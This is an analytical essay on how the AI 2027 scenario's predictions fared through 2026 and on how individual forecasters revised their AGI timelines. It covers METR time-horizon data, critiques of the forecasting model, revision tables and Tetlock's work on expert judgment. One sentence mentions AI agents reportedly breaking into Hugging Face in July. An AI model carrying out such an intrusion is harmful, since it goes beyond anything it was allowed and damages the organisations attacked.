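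This adjustment delayed the start of the takeoff by about half a year and its end by about a year. The takeoff then lasts two years, instead of one year as in the scenario. Kokotajlo, one of the two graders, still expected a takeoff of about one year, so he did not adopt the rescaled timetable unchanged as his own forecast.

News reports sometimes conflated these results. Observer wrote that the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032 because of the slower pace. Those years are later than the grading implies, and appear to be the two graders' personal medians at the time for full coding automation, an earlier milestone than AGI.

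### How the yardstick changes the result

The time horizon got two scores because the graph published with AI 2027 contained an error. The graph showed how METR's time horizon would grow if the scenario came true, but its curve didn't match what the authors' model produced. The horizon had grown 0.66 times as fast as the published curve predicted, and 1.04 times as fast as predicted by a central curve from the model, chosen from the runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027.

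Those two scores put the start of the takeoff almost a year apart, although they use the same measurements of the same AI systems. The corrected curve is the better test of what the model predicted in April 2025, but the mistaken curve is a fair test of what AI 2027 told the public. Someone who had planned around the published graph would have been right to conclude that progress was slower than predicted.

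In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its time horizons, which showed faster recent growth than the old version, and the authors adjusted their grading to match. The slow growth behind the later dates they gave in December had come partly from the way METR was measuring.

AI 2027's forecast of AI's effect on research speed started too high. When the authors wrote the scenario, they thought AI was already helping researchers a fair amount. In a later randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of the year was close to their original estimate for its start.

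Suppose they had expected AI to raise research speed from 1.3 to 1.5 times normal over the year, but later decided that it had gone from 1.1 to 1.3 (the numbers are invented). The increase would match their prediction, but research speed would end the year at the scenario's starting level, so the measured pace would be zero. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project suggested that this grade was arguably too harsh for that reason.

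The lower starting point still counts against the scenario's dates, because more progress is needed to reach its milestones. But if AI's contribution is growing from that lower base as fast as predicted, progress is behind by a fixed amount of time, whereas with slow growth it would keep falling further behind. Dividing all the remaining months by a low pace would then exaggerate the delay.

### The August 2026 regrading

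In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which predictions it included and how it combined them. At its central figure of 75%, the 21 months to the start of 2027 become 28, so the Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

A reader can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 75% came from new evidence, because the authors also changed the test. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had included the poor SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. They also split the effect of AI on research speed into one estimate for publicly available models and another for companies' internal ones. It made sense to remove old predictions, since the aim in August was to assess where AI stood then.

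If the two figures were comparable averages since April 2025, they would imply that progress had recently sped up considerably. An average of 65% over the first nine months and 75% over the first sixteen and a half requires about 87% over the last seven and a half. If the rest of the scenario unfolded at 87%, AC would arrive in June 2027, about six weeks earlier than at 75%. The choice between the recent and the average pace mattered little in August because less than nine months of the scenario's timetable for AC remained.

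AI 2027's biggest miss was its prediction that the public would treat AI as a much more important issue by then. The survey its authors used to measure this showed no progress. They wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A commenter replied that they were judging from the sort of people they talk to. He said that most people who had heard about AI agents breaking into the company Hugging Face in July had dismissed it as hype. One author conceded that outsiders should trust the survey more than the authors' impressions.

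Another commenter argued that this measure shouldn't affect timelines at all, since AI doesn't improve more slowly when the public ignores it. The authors seemed open to removing it, which would have made their predicted dates earlier.

The scenario also did badly on China. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power. The authors thought they would probably have heard by August if this had happened. The scenario did better on the technical gap, putting Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, while one comparison of capabilities put them four months behind. The authors doubted the true gap was that small, because it would mean China already had a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview. They also thought leading American companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario gave OpenBrain.

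No single pace can describe mistakes like these. The Chinese government may never consolidate its AI projects, and slow growth in benchmark scores is no reason to assume that it will do so a third later than the scenario predicted.

The August result had a modest effect on the authors' forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his AC date only one month earlier because of it, since it agreed with his three other methods. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent of the grading. They extrapolate from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up of coding, and the grading also uses versions of all three.

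### Can one pace describe an accelerating scenario?

AI 2027 predicted gradual progress in 2025 and very fast progress in 2027. In a discussion on *sorenj's shortform*, a commenter objected that events had only reached the part of the scenario that was easy to predict, and that its authors had pointed this out. Two forecasts can make nearly the same predictions for the first year and entirely different ones for later years.

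The corrected AI 2027 curve for time horizons, which progress matched at the end of 2025, reaches an 80% horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. METR's best published 80% horizon in early May 2026 was a little over three hours. It would have to double every six or seven weeks to reach 120 hours by December. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours, a tenth of the prediction. The score of 1.04 in February was therefore weak evidence that the horizon would still be on the curve at the end of the year.

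The shape of that curve was also the main target of a long critique that the physicist and blogger titotal published in June 2025. One version of the authors' original model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

$$T\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{\,n-1})=10\,T\,(1-0.9^n)$$

The total time for *n* doublings never exceeds 10*T*, however large *n* is, where *T* is the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal objected that the model would predict a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of AI's starting capability. He also argued that the model fitted past data poorly and that the published graph did not show the model's real output.

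The formula also shows why a year of data can't settle the dispute. Three ordinary doublings take 3*T* months and three accelerating ones take 2.7*T*, a difference that is hard to detect when the measurements are noisy. The difference is large after ten doublings, which take 10*T* months at the ordinary pace and 6.5*T* at the accelerating one.

AI 2027's best argument for acceleration is that an AI able to do every task that people can do would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. This doesn't show that the acceleration had begun by 2025 or that 10% is the right rate. The forecasters have since accepted much of the criticism, corrected the graph and replaced the model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project called its reliance on time horizons a huge weakness, because people disagree strongly about how much the trend should accelerate,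 and began giving more weight to other measures. Lifland said he was glad he had not taken the old model's output at face value. It had put a superhuman coder in December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes.

Replacing the model does not fix the grading, because the score of 1.04 compares reality with a curve from the model titotal criticised. That curve was right about 2025, but a much less dramatic curve would have been too.

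### Authors grading themselves

The authors wrote the predictions, chose how to measure them, decided which had come true and weighted the results. But they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its outcome so that others could check their work, and 65% is not a flattering grade. Outsiders' own estimates were similar. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which is a pace of about 80%. One reader, looking back at his November 2025 review, thought he would have put the pace at 75% to 80%.

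Self-grading is a bigger concern for the qualitative predictions, which leave more room for generosity. Readers of the February grading raised several examples with the AI Futures Project. One pointed out that the group's own graph gave Agent-1 an 80% time horizon between a week and a month. No real model was close to that, so he asked why the group had marked most of the claims about Agent-1 as correct. Another objected to the verdict that AI's ability to help make biological weapons was on track. The group had cited OpenAI and Anthropic raising their safety levels, but Anthropic had done so because it couldn't rule out the danger, which is a weaker claim than having found it.

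The authors also missed a difference that counted against their scenario. In it, OpenBrain makes a lot of progress with models it doesn't release. A reader thought real companies were releasing their best coding agents within about a month, and Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. He now seems to have conceded too much, because by the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than anything it had released.

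### The 2021 story

AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's second scenario. He published the first, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. He had meant to continue it to AGI, but by his own account he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The period it covers has now almost passed.

Astral Codex Ten described Kokotajlo's story in 2025 as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years. The blog's writer was by then a co-author of AI 2027, so this isn't an independent verdict. But the story also impressed others, including OpenAI, which hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it.

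AI 2027 made mistakes in both directions. American chip controls came much sooner than it predicted, but AI propaganda has so far been less effective than it suggested. Some critics have counted the propaganda forecast against it, but Kokotajlo has pointed out that AI 2027 didn't predict much propaganda by mid-2026.

The 2021 story had fewer numbers than AI 2027, and nobody seems to have calculated an overall pace for it. If someone did, chip controls would score well above 1 and propaganda well below it. The average might be close to 1, but it would be a poor guide to when anything else in the story would happen. AI 2027's technical measures probably move together more closely than the 2021 predictions did, because they all depend on how capable the models are, unlike its predictions about governments and the public.

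### Ahead of schedule in November?

The AI Futures Project has not published another full grading since August, but in November it compared the scenario with events on one important measure. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, studying how fast the company's models were improving and why. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account, gives the main figures. Anthropic's internal capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year from then on. METR estimated that progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

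METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI (the original speed of 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). They calculated that this was five months ahead of AI 2027.

On this measure the scenario had been too slow: about 24 months of its predicted progress had happened in 19 months, or about 1.26 times the predicted pace. In February, the effect of AI on research speed had been one of the measures that pulled the overall pace down to 65% of the scenario's. Less than three months before, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the authors' model forecasts.

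The figure of 1.7 refers to overall AI progress, whereas the scenario predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Better software is only one source of AI progress. If it supplied half of the total and more computing power supplied the rest, the scenario's 1.9 would make overall progress 1.45 times as fast, well below 1.7.

The conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused half of it, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.45 times, which on this rough conversion is almost exactly what the scenario predicted for the end of the year. METR's wider range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, with AI causing 80% of the acceleration, the speed-up due to AI would be 1.24 times, and the scenario would still be ahead of reality.

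Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version of the report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, endorsed METR's findings at first but later became less comfortable with them. He thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of the acceleration, whereas METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training.

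Unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, without a lasting change in speed. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this, as thezvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Because the February and August gradings relied largely on public information, they may have underestimated how far along the leading companies were.

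In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Her agreement adds little independent support because she relied on the same public report as everyone else and had not seen the full version.

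Evidence from ordinary work, however, suggests slower progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's data on its own research tasks to estimate how long a task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than AI 2027 predicted. Naam attributes this to the messiness of real work. METR's findings about Anthropic rest mostly on tests with clear right answers, so both could be right about what they measured. AI could be improving twice as fast on well-defined problems and much more slowly on the rest of a researcher's job.

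Several of the scenario's predictions are for the end of 2026, including that the leading company will have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. The authors said in February that even knowing how these predictions turn out probably wouldn't make them highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

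## How individual forecasters moved their dates, 2018 to 2026

Grading a scenario shows how far off its predictions were, but to see how forecasters reacted, we need dates that the same people gave before and after the news came in. Kokotajlo and Lifland have left the fullest records. In early 2026, AI Futures Project used the two men's old posts, tweets and survey answers to list each one's median dates for AGI, with reasons where anyone could remember them.

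### Two records

Kokotajlo's medians:

| When | Median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | None (inferred from a 30% chance by 2040) |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | None (inferred from a 40% chance by 2040) |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland and a colleague's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work |
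| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Events running slower than AI 2027 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None, but the group had just released its new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |

Lifland's medians:

| When | Median | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Similar to the forecast of Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk |
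| July 2022 | 2050 | Fast progress on MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4, and perhaps Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early runs of the AI 2027 timelines model, and high scores on RE-Bench |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down |
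| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the replacement model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The replacement model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

The April 2026 dates are the January ones minus 1.5 years, the approximate change that *Q1 2026 timelines update* gives for both men.

The medians in the oldest entries are uncertain because they are inferred from single probabilities. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave AI a 30% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, and the group guessed that this meant a median of about 2070. If we assume instead that he thought the chance was the same every year, his 2018 median would be 2061 and his early 2020 median would be 2047. We know only that one probability rose by ten points in two years.

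The fall from 2050 to 2030 took less than a year. OpenAI released GPT-3 during those months and Cotra published a long report on AI timelines, but the record doesn't say whether either of them moved him. The two dates also refer to different milestones. (Even the simpler facts are shaky, since the history puts his arrival at OpenAI in both early and late 2022.)

Lifland wrote that he had forgotten exactly why his median went from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, so any reasons given for those two changes are guesses. They make up 15 of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025, the largest revision in either table since 2021.

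The records are much better from 2025, when both men were publishing regularly. In January of that year Kokotajlo's median forecast was about two and a half years away, and a year later it was almost five.

### What the newspapers reported

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 between the publication of AI 2027 and January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Newspapers made the delay look much longer by comparing 2027, the authors' most likely year, with a median or a model output.

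The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also mistook the date on the front page of the new model's website for Kokotajlo's forecast. The page used Lifland's inputs by default, and Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did. AI Futures Project has since changed the default.

As late as October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. By then he had twice moved his median to an earlier date, and it was no later than about February 2029, close to what it had been when AI 2027 came out.

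The group made this mistake easy to make by giving its old medians little prominence and putting a year in the scenario's title. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing in early 2024. The median moved later before they published, but changing the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so they kept the original dates. In November 2025, AI Futures Project added a note about this to the scenario.

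### New models and new data

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 moved the forecast date for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because of corrected mistakes and new assumptions rather than disappointing measurements.

Some of the new assumptions, taken alone, would have moved the dates earlier. Lifland told AXRP that in the old model he gave a 45% weight to time horizons growing faster than exponentially, because other people disagreed with him and he had little data. In the new model he gave it 90%.

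Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's, because he had never fully trusted the old model. He had put a superhuman coder in 2030, and in January 2026 he put the somewhat easier Automated Coder (AC) in early 2032. He still adjusts the model's results by hand. His January date for AC was 1.5 years later than the model's, and his date for AGI was 1.5 years earlier because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will automate chip research and the wider economy. When a forecaster makes adjustments like these, a five-year change in the model is weak evidence of how far their own dates should move.

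The April 2026 revision was based more on data. According to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, both men had been using a doubling time of 5.5 months for METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

We can get a rough idea of how much each change mattered by assuming purely exponential growth from an 80% horizon of one hour, with 2,000 hours in a working year:

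| Doubling time | Horizon required for AC | Months until AC |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 |

The faster doubling time explains between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 25-month change, and the lower requirement explains the rest. (Kokotajlo's actual date for AC moved by only about 18 months, partly because his model already assumes that growth will speed up.)

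I would trust Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time more than his lower requirement for AC, because METR measured the time horizons, while nobody has measured the horizon that AC requires. He may also have counted Opus 4.6 twice, since its long time horizon helped to justify the shorter doubling time and its impressiveness justified the lower requirement. That is fine if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon suggested, but if it was impressive mainly because it could do long tasks, he used the same fact twice. Lifland brought his AC date forward by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, and the update does not list a lower requirement among his reasons.

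### August: a new method and a new condition

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed their methods a lot and their dates only slightly. Their new favourite method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, and asks when it will be high enough for AC. Kokotajlo thought that uplift was 2 in August, that it would need to be 20 for AC, and that the excess over one was doubling every five months:

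$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

That puts AC in about May 2028.

Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months after AI Futures Project corrected for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, whom he respects, thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months the same formula gives about 15 months, or November 2027, so deferring to them made his forecast half a year later. He had good reason to be careful with the surveys. The first survey figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was an average from a later survey, so some of the apparent growth could come from the change of method.

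The new method agreed well with the old one, but this is only somewhat reassuring because people chose the inputs. The group tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that it might have unconsciously favored ones that fit its existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simplified version before he set his own inputs.

When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the August forecast, one of the forecasters said no, because they already expected a series of increasingly powerful models. Leaving the forecast unchanged was right if Astra was about as strong as they had expected.

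The August forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them harder to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks AC needs 30 months of uninterrupted work and sees a 40% chance of a one-year pause along the way. Her expected date is almost 35 months away if she allows for the pause, and 30 months away if she assumes there won't be one. Switching to the second assumption would move her date nearly five months earlier without any new evidence, while the date of a forecaster who had always assumed full speed would stay the same.

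AI developers have since paused some of their training over safety concerns, so the assumption has started to matter. Suppose these pauses delay progress by three months. A forecaster who is predicting what will actually happen, and who had not expected the pauses, should move her date three months later. A forecaster who assumes full speed could keep her date, because the pauses break her assumption, or she could assume full speed only from today and also move her date three months later. "As fast as is technically feasible" allows both readings. In November the group assumed only that there would be no "substantial deliberate slowdown", so its forecast may now allow for short pauses.

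### The November revision

The group's November forecasts focused on another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has reached SAR when it would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so at least one of them must have had a TED-AI median earlier than 2028.

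METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single cause of the change in dates. The forecasters produced one set of new dates by keeping the old model and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In the median remaining simulation, SAR arrives in February 2027. This is an application of Bayes' rule, and it works if the model is roughly right and only its inputs were uncertain. But the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, which is also a reason to think the model is wrong. In that case, the remaining simulations, which are among the fastest it produced, might be a bad guide to what happens next.

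The group also made simpler extrapolations, which put SAR between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. These support a large revision even without the filtered model, but they don't support a date as early as February 2027.

thezvi noted that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who took that figure seriously should have made part of the revision in September. It seems reasonable to have waited until November to move further, because a company's estimate of its own progress deserves less trust than an outside investigation, even a partly redacted one.

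Others read the autumn's evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Naam thought the data on ordinary work inside AI companies warranted a revision in the opposite direction.

### Long runs in one direction

Lifland's first five revisions all moved his median date earlier, by 10, 12, 3, 3 and 1 years. A median date normally moves later as time passes without the predicted event, so either AI kept progressing faster than he expected or he revised too little each time.

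His reason for the 2021 date suggests that he underreacted. He had been discounting short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were biased toward them, or had become interested because they already believed in short timelines. If he gave up this discount gradually over the next four years, he could have dropped it sooner. But ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first METR time horizons all arrived during those years, and even a well-calibrated forecaster might have been surprised several times in a row.

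Nordhaus's test checks whether one revision helps to predict the next. Applied to all nine of Lifland's changes up to April 2026, it gives a coefficient of about 0.6, which would mean strong underreaction. Without the first pair of changes, the coefficient falls to about 0.3. The test isn't meant for medians, and several of these medians come from memory. I wouldn't put any weight on the coefficient, but his early revisions were large and in the same direction.

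Kokotajlo's changes also come in runs. The first four brought his date earlier, the next four pushed it later, and the three since then (April, August and November 2026) brought it earlier again. In eight of the ten pairs of consecutive changes, both changes went in the same direction. If each direction were equally likely every time, eight or more pairs would match about 5% of the time.

This also looks like underreaction, but part of the pattern may come from how often he gave forecasts. He said "end of 2029" in August 2025, "around 2030" in November and "December 2030" in January, which may be one gradual revision reported three times. A forecaster who speaks often will show more changes in a row than one who speaks once a year, even if their beliefs change in the same way.

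Extrapolating from a forecaster's past revisions would also have been risky. By April 2025, Lifland's median had fallen for four years, and someone extrapolating that trend could have advised him to move it straight to the late 2020s. Within seven months his median was 2035. A year after that, he expected SAR in 2027.

### Cotra's ten years

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called "biological anchors", was for a time the most influential forecast in the field. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She based her estimates on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up and the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, as chips became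 cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew. Her median date was about 2050.

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from about 15% to 35%. A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, so at 15% she should have given at most a 43% chance (15/35) to later reaching 35% or higher. A rise that large could therefore have been fairly likely, and its size isn't a sign of error.

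It is debatable whether she changed her forecast because of events or because of further thought and conversation. She gave six main reasons, and only two were about events: larger models had kept improving without running into an obvious obstacle, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She admitted that she hadn't been following those benchmarks closely and didn't know how much weight to give them.

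Her other reasons came from reconsidering her earlier views. She had decided that AI wouldn't need to transform everything directly if it could automate research. She thought it might not need training on very long tasks. She gave separate weight to the possibility that a scaled-up GPT would be enough, and she allowed for early AI systems attracting more money and speeding up further research.

All four arguments could have been made in 2020. If they were good, she could have moved her date then, and a critic could fairly say that she was too slow to consider them in her original report. In her defence, people rarely re-examine an assumption until something prompts them to, and watching language models write working code makes it much easier to take seriously the idea that they might automate research. In that case the event causes the revision, even though the forecaster gives an argument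 as a reason. Kokotajlo suspected that this had happened with his own move to 2028.

### Greenblatt and Hassabis

Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has published his own forecasts and influenced other people's. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is a good example of a forecaster stating which prediction failed and by how much. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results to be about four times METR's figure, but it was about 20 times, and perhaps more than 100. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, however, the horizon was still two or three times shorter than METR's. He revised toward faster progress, and readers can check whether that revision fits the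 error, which they can't do when a forecaster publishes only a new date.

Even careful forecasters can be unsure what they believe. A commenter on *Q1 2026 timelines update*, apparently Greenblatt, first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, who were about two years apart on AC at the time. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided he was very near Lifland on both AC and TED-AI, and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If an expert's answer can shift by a sizeable part of that two-year gap in one conversation, a published revision of six months may mean very little.

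Company leaders tend to give ranges without probabilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* traces how Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, changed his forecast for AGI. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away. He suggested about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 that October. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said.

If he expects that to continue, he should move to the nearer date now. But he may only have been describing the past year. His dates also might not be pure forecasts, since he has acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

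### Most of them moved together

In April 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch compiled the AGI forecasts of people who had made at least two with specific dates and some indication of uncertainty. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 most moved their dates later, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Benjamin Todd, of 80,000 Hours, moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier.

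Following individuals avoids the turnover in respondents that affects repeated surveys, but the compilation has other weaknesses. It treats fairly different milestones as AGI, and its compiler had to guess some of the uncertainty ranges. He also rounded the time of each forecast to one of four dates, so the chart can't show who moved first. The compilation probably also leaves out many people who didn't change their minds, because they had little reason to publish a second forecast.

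The compiler, who had also moved his date earlier, took the pattern as a reason to revise further. That would make sense if he thought he had been slow to absorb the evidence. But if everyone had already reacted fully to the same few months of news, revising further would count that news twice.

### Shared evidence and imitation

Forecasters who read the same reports should often move their dates together. In early 2026 nearly all of them were looking at METR's revised time horizons and at Claude Opus 4.6. We would expect unanimous revisions from independent forecasters who had all slightly underestimated AI progress.

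But these forecasters aren't independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which Cotra and Paul Christiano, two of the most prominent people to voice alarm in November, are married to each other. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. Lifland's 2021 forecast resembled Karnofsky's, which drew on Cotra's report, and Lifland thinks Cotra's revision may have contributed to his own later one. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies still predicted even earlier dates.

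Each of these people may be right to listen to the others, but this makes their agreement misleading to an outsider who counts how many forecasters hold a similar view. Suppose three forecasters working alone would say 2028, 2032 and 2036. After they talk, each moves halfway toward the average of the other two, so they now say 2031, 2032 and 2033. The spread has fallen from eight years to two, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. An outsider who sees only the final dates will think the question is nearly settled.

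Shared evidence can make forecasts converge, so convergence alone doesn't show that forecasters are imitating each other. An online comment, apparently by Lifland, discussed how people should update if time horizons were doubling every four months instead of seven. He thought that Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, should go down a bit. Lifland, at 20% to 25%, would stay about where he was, and people at 10% or less should probably go up. All three would be responding sensibly to the same moderate news, and their forecasts would end up closer together.

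In August 2021 Kokotajlo's median was 2029, and Lifland's that year was 2060. By April 2025, when they had worked together for over a year, the gap had shrunk from 31 years to three. Kokotajlo had moved by one year and Lifland by 29. Lifland says the people he spent time with were part of the reason for at least one of his moves. The record doesn't show how large a part, and the evidence may also have favoured Kokotajlo's forecast.

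After that, their dates mostly moved in parallel, about four years apart in both January and April 2026. This is some evidence against simple imitation, since two people who share an office and copy each other should keep getting closer. But sharing a model can also produce parallel moves. When the group found mistakes in its timelines model in 2025, correcting them pushed Lifland's date later, and both men then used the model that replaced it. A flaw in the new model could move both their dates in the wrong direction.

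In August 2026 a reader pointed out that the forecasters' dates weren't converging even as Kokotajlo's date approached. Measured as a ratio of the time remaining, they had been diverging. One of the forecasters replied that this was causing him increasing angst and that they should discuss it among themselves. By November they agreed that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. METR's report alone could explain that agreement, but each of them would have had to write down a date after reading the report and before talking to the other to separate its effect from that of their discussions.

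## Reasons forecasters give for not revising

After METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, several forecasters quickly moved their forecast dates earlier. Forecasters who keep their dates after a surprise usually explain why, and keeping them is sometimes the right decision. The best evidence on how to tell when it is right comes from political forecasting.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts on politics and economics for almost twenty years and published the results in a 2005 book. He asked, for example, whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts barely beat a "chimp" that gives three outcomes equal probability.

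Some did better than others. Tetlock placed them on a scale from hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, to foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were more accurate. They also revised differently, which Tetlock could measure because he compared each expert's change of mind with what Bayes' rule required. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review, gives the average share of the required revision that each group made:

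| | Hedgehogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| After a wrong forecast | 19% | 59% |
| After a correct forecast | 80% | 60% |

Foxes fell short by about the same proportion either way, while hedgehogs accepted good news about their theories and mostly ignored bad news.

Consider an expert who is 80% confident in her theory and gives an event a 20% chance if she is right and an 80% chance if her rivals are. If the event happens, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 50%. At the rates in the table, a fox would go down to 62% and a hedgehog only to 74%. If she then makes another forecast at the same odds and it comes true, Bayes' rule returns her to 80%, since the success cancels the failure. The fox would be at 77% and the hedgehog at 88%, which is higher than where the hedgehog started.

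Tetlock's experts answered a survey, probably often without much thought, and their public reputations didn't depend on the answers. People who publish AI forecasts under their own names have more reason to think carefully, but also more reason to defend their forecasts afterward.

Refusing to revise a forecast can sometimes help. Tetlock divided the question of Canada's possible breakup into many detailed scenarios and asked forecasters for the probability of each. Their probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%, and 209% among the foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once they had imagined it. A hedgehog who dismisses a vivid new scenario may be avoiding this mistake.

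### Seven defences

The experts Tetlock studied defended themselves in seven ways when their forecasts failed. Tetlock accepted that any of these defenses could be valid in a particular case. But experts who used them heavily tended to stay as confident as before, while those who didn't use them became less confident. LeCompte notes that hedgehogs relied on them more than foxes did.

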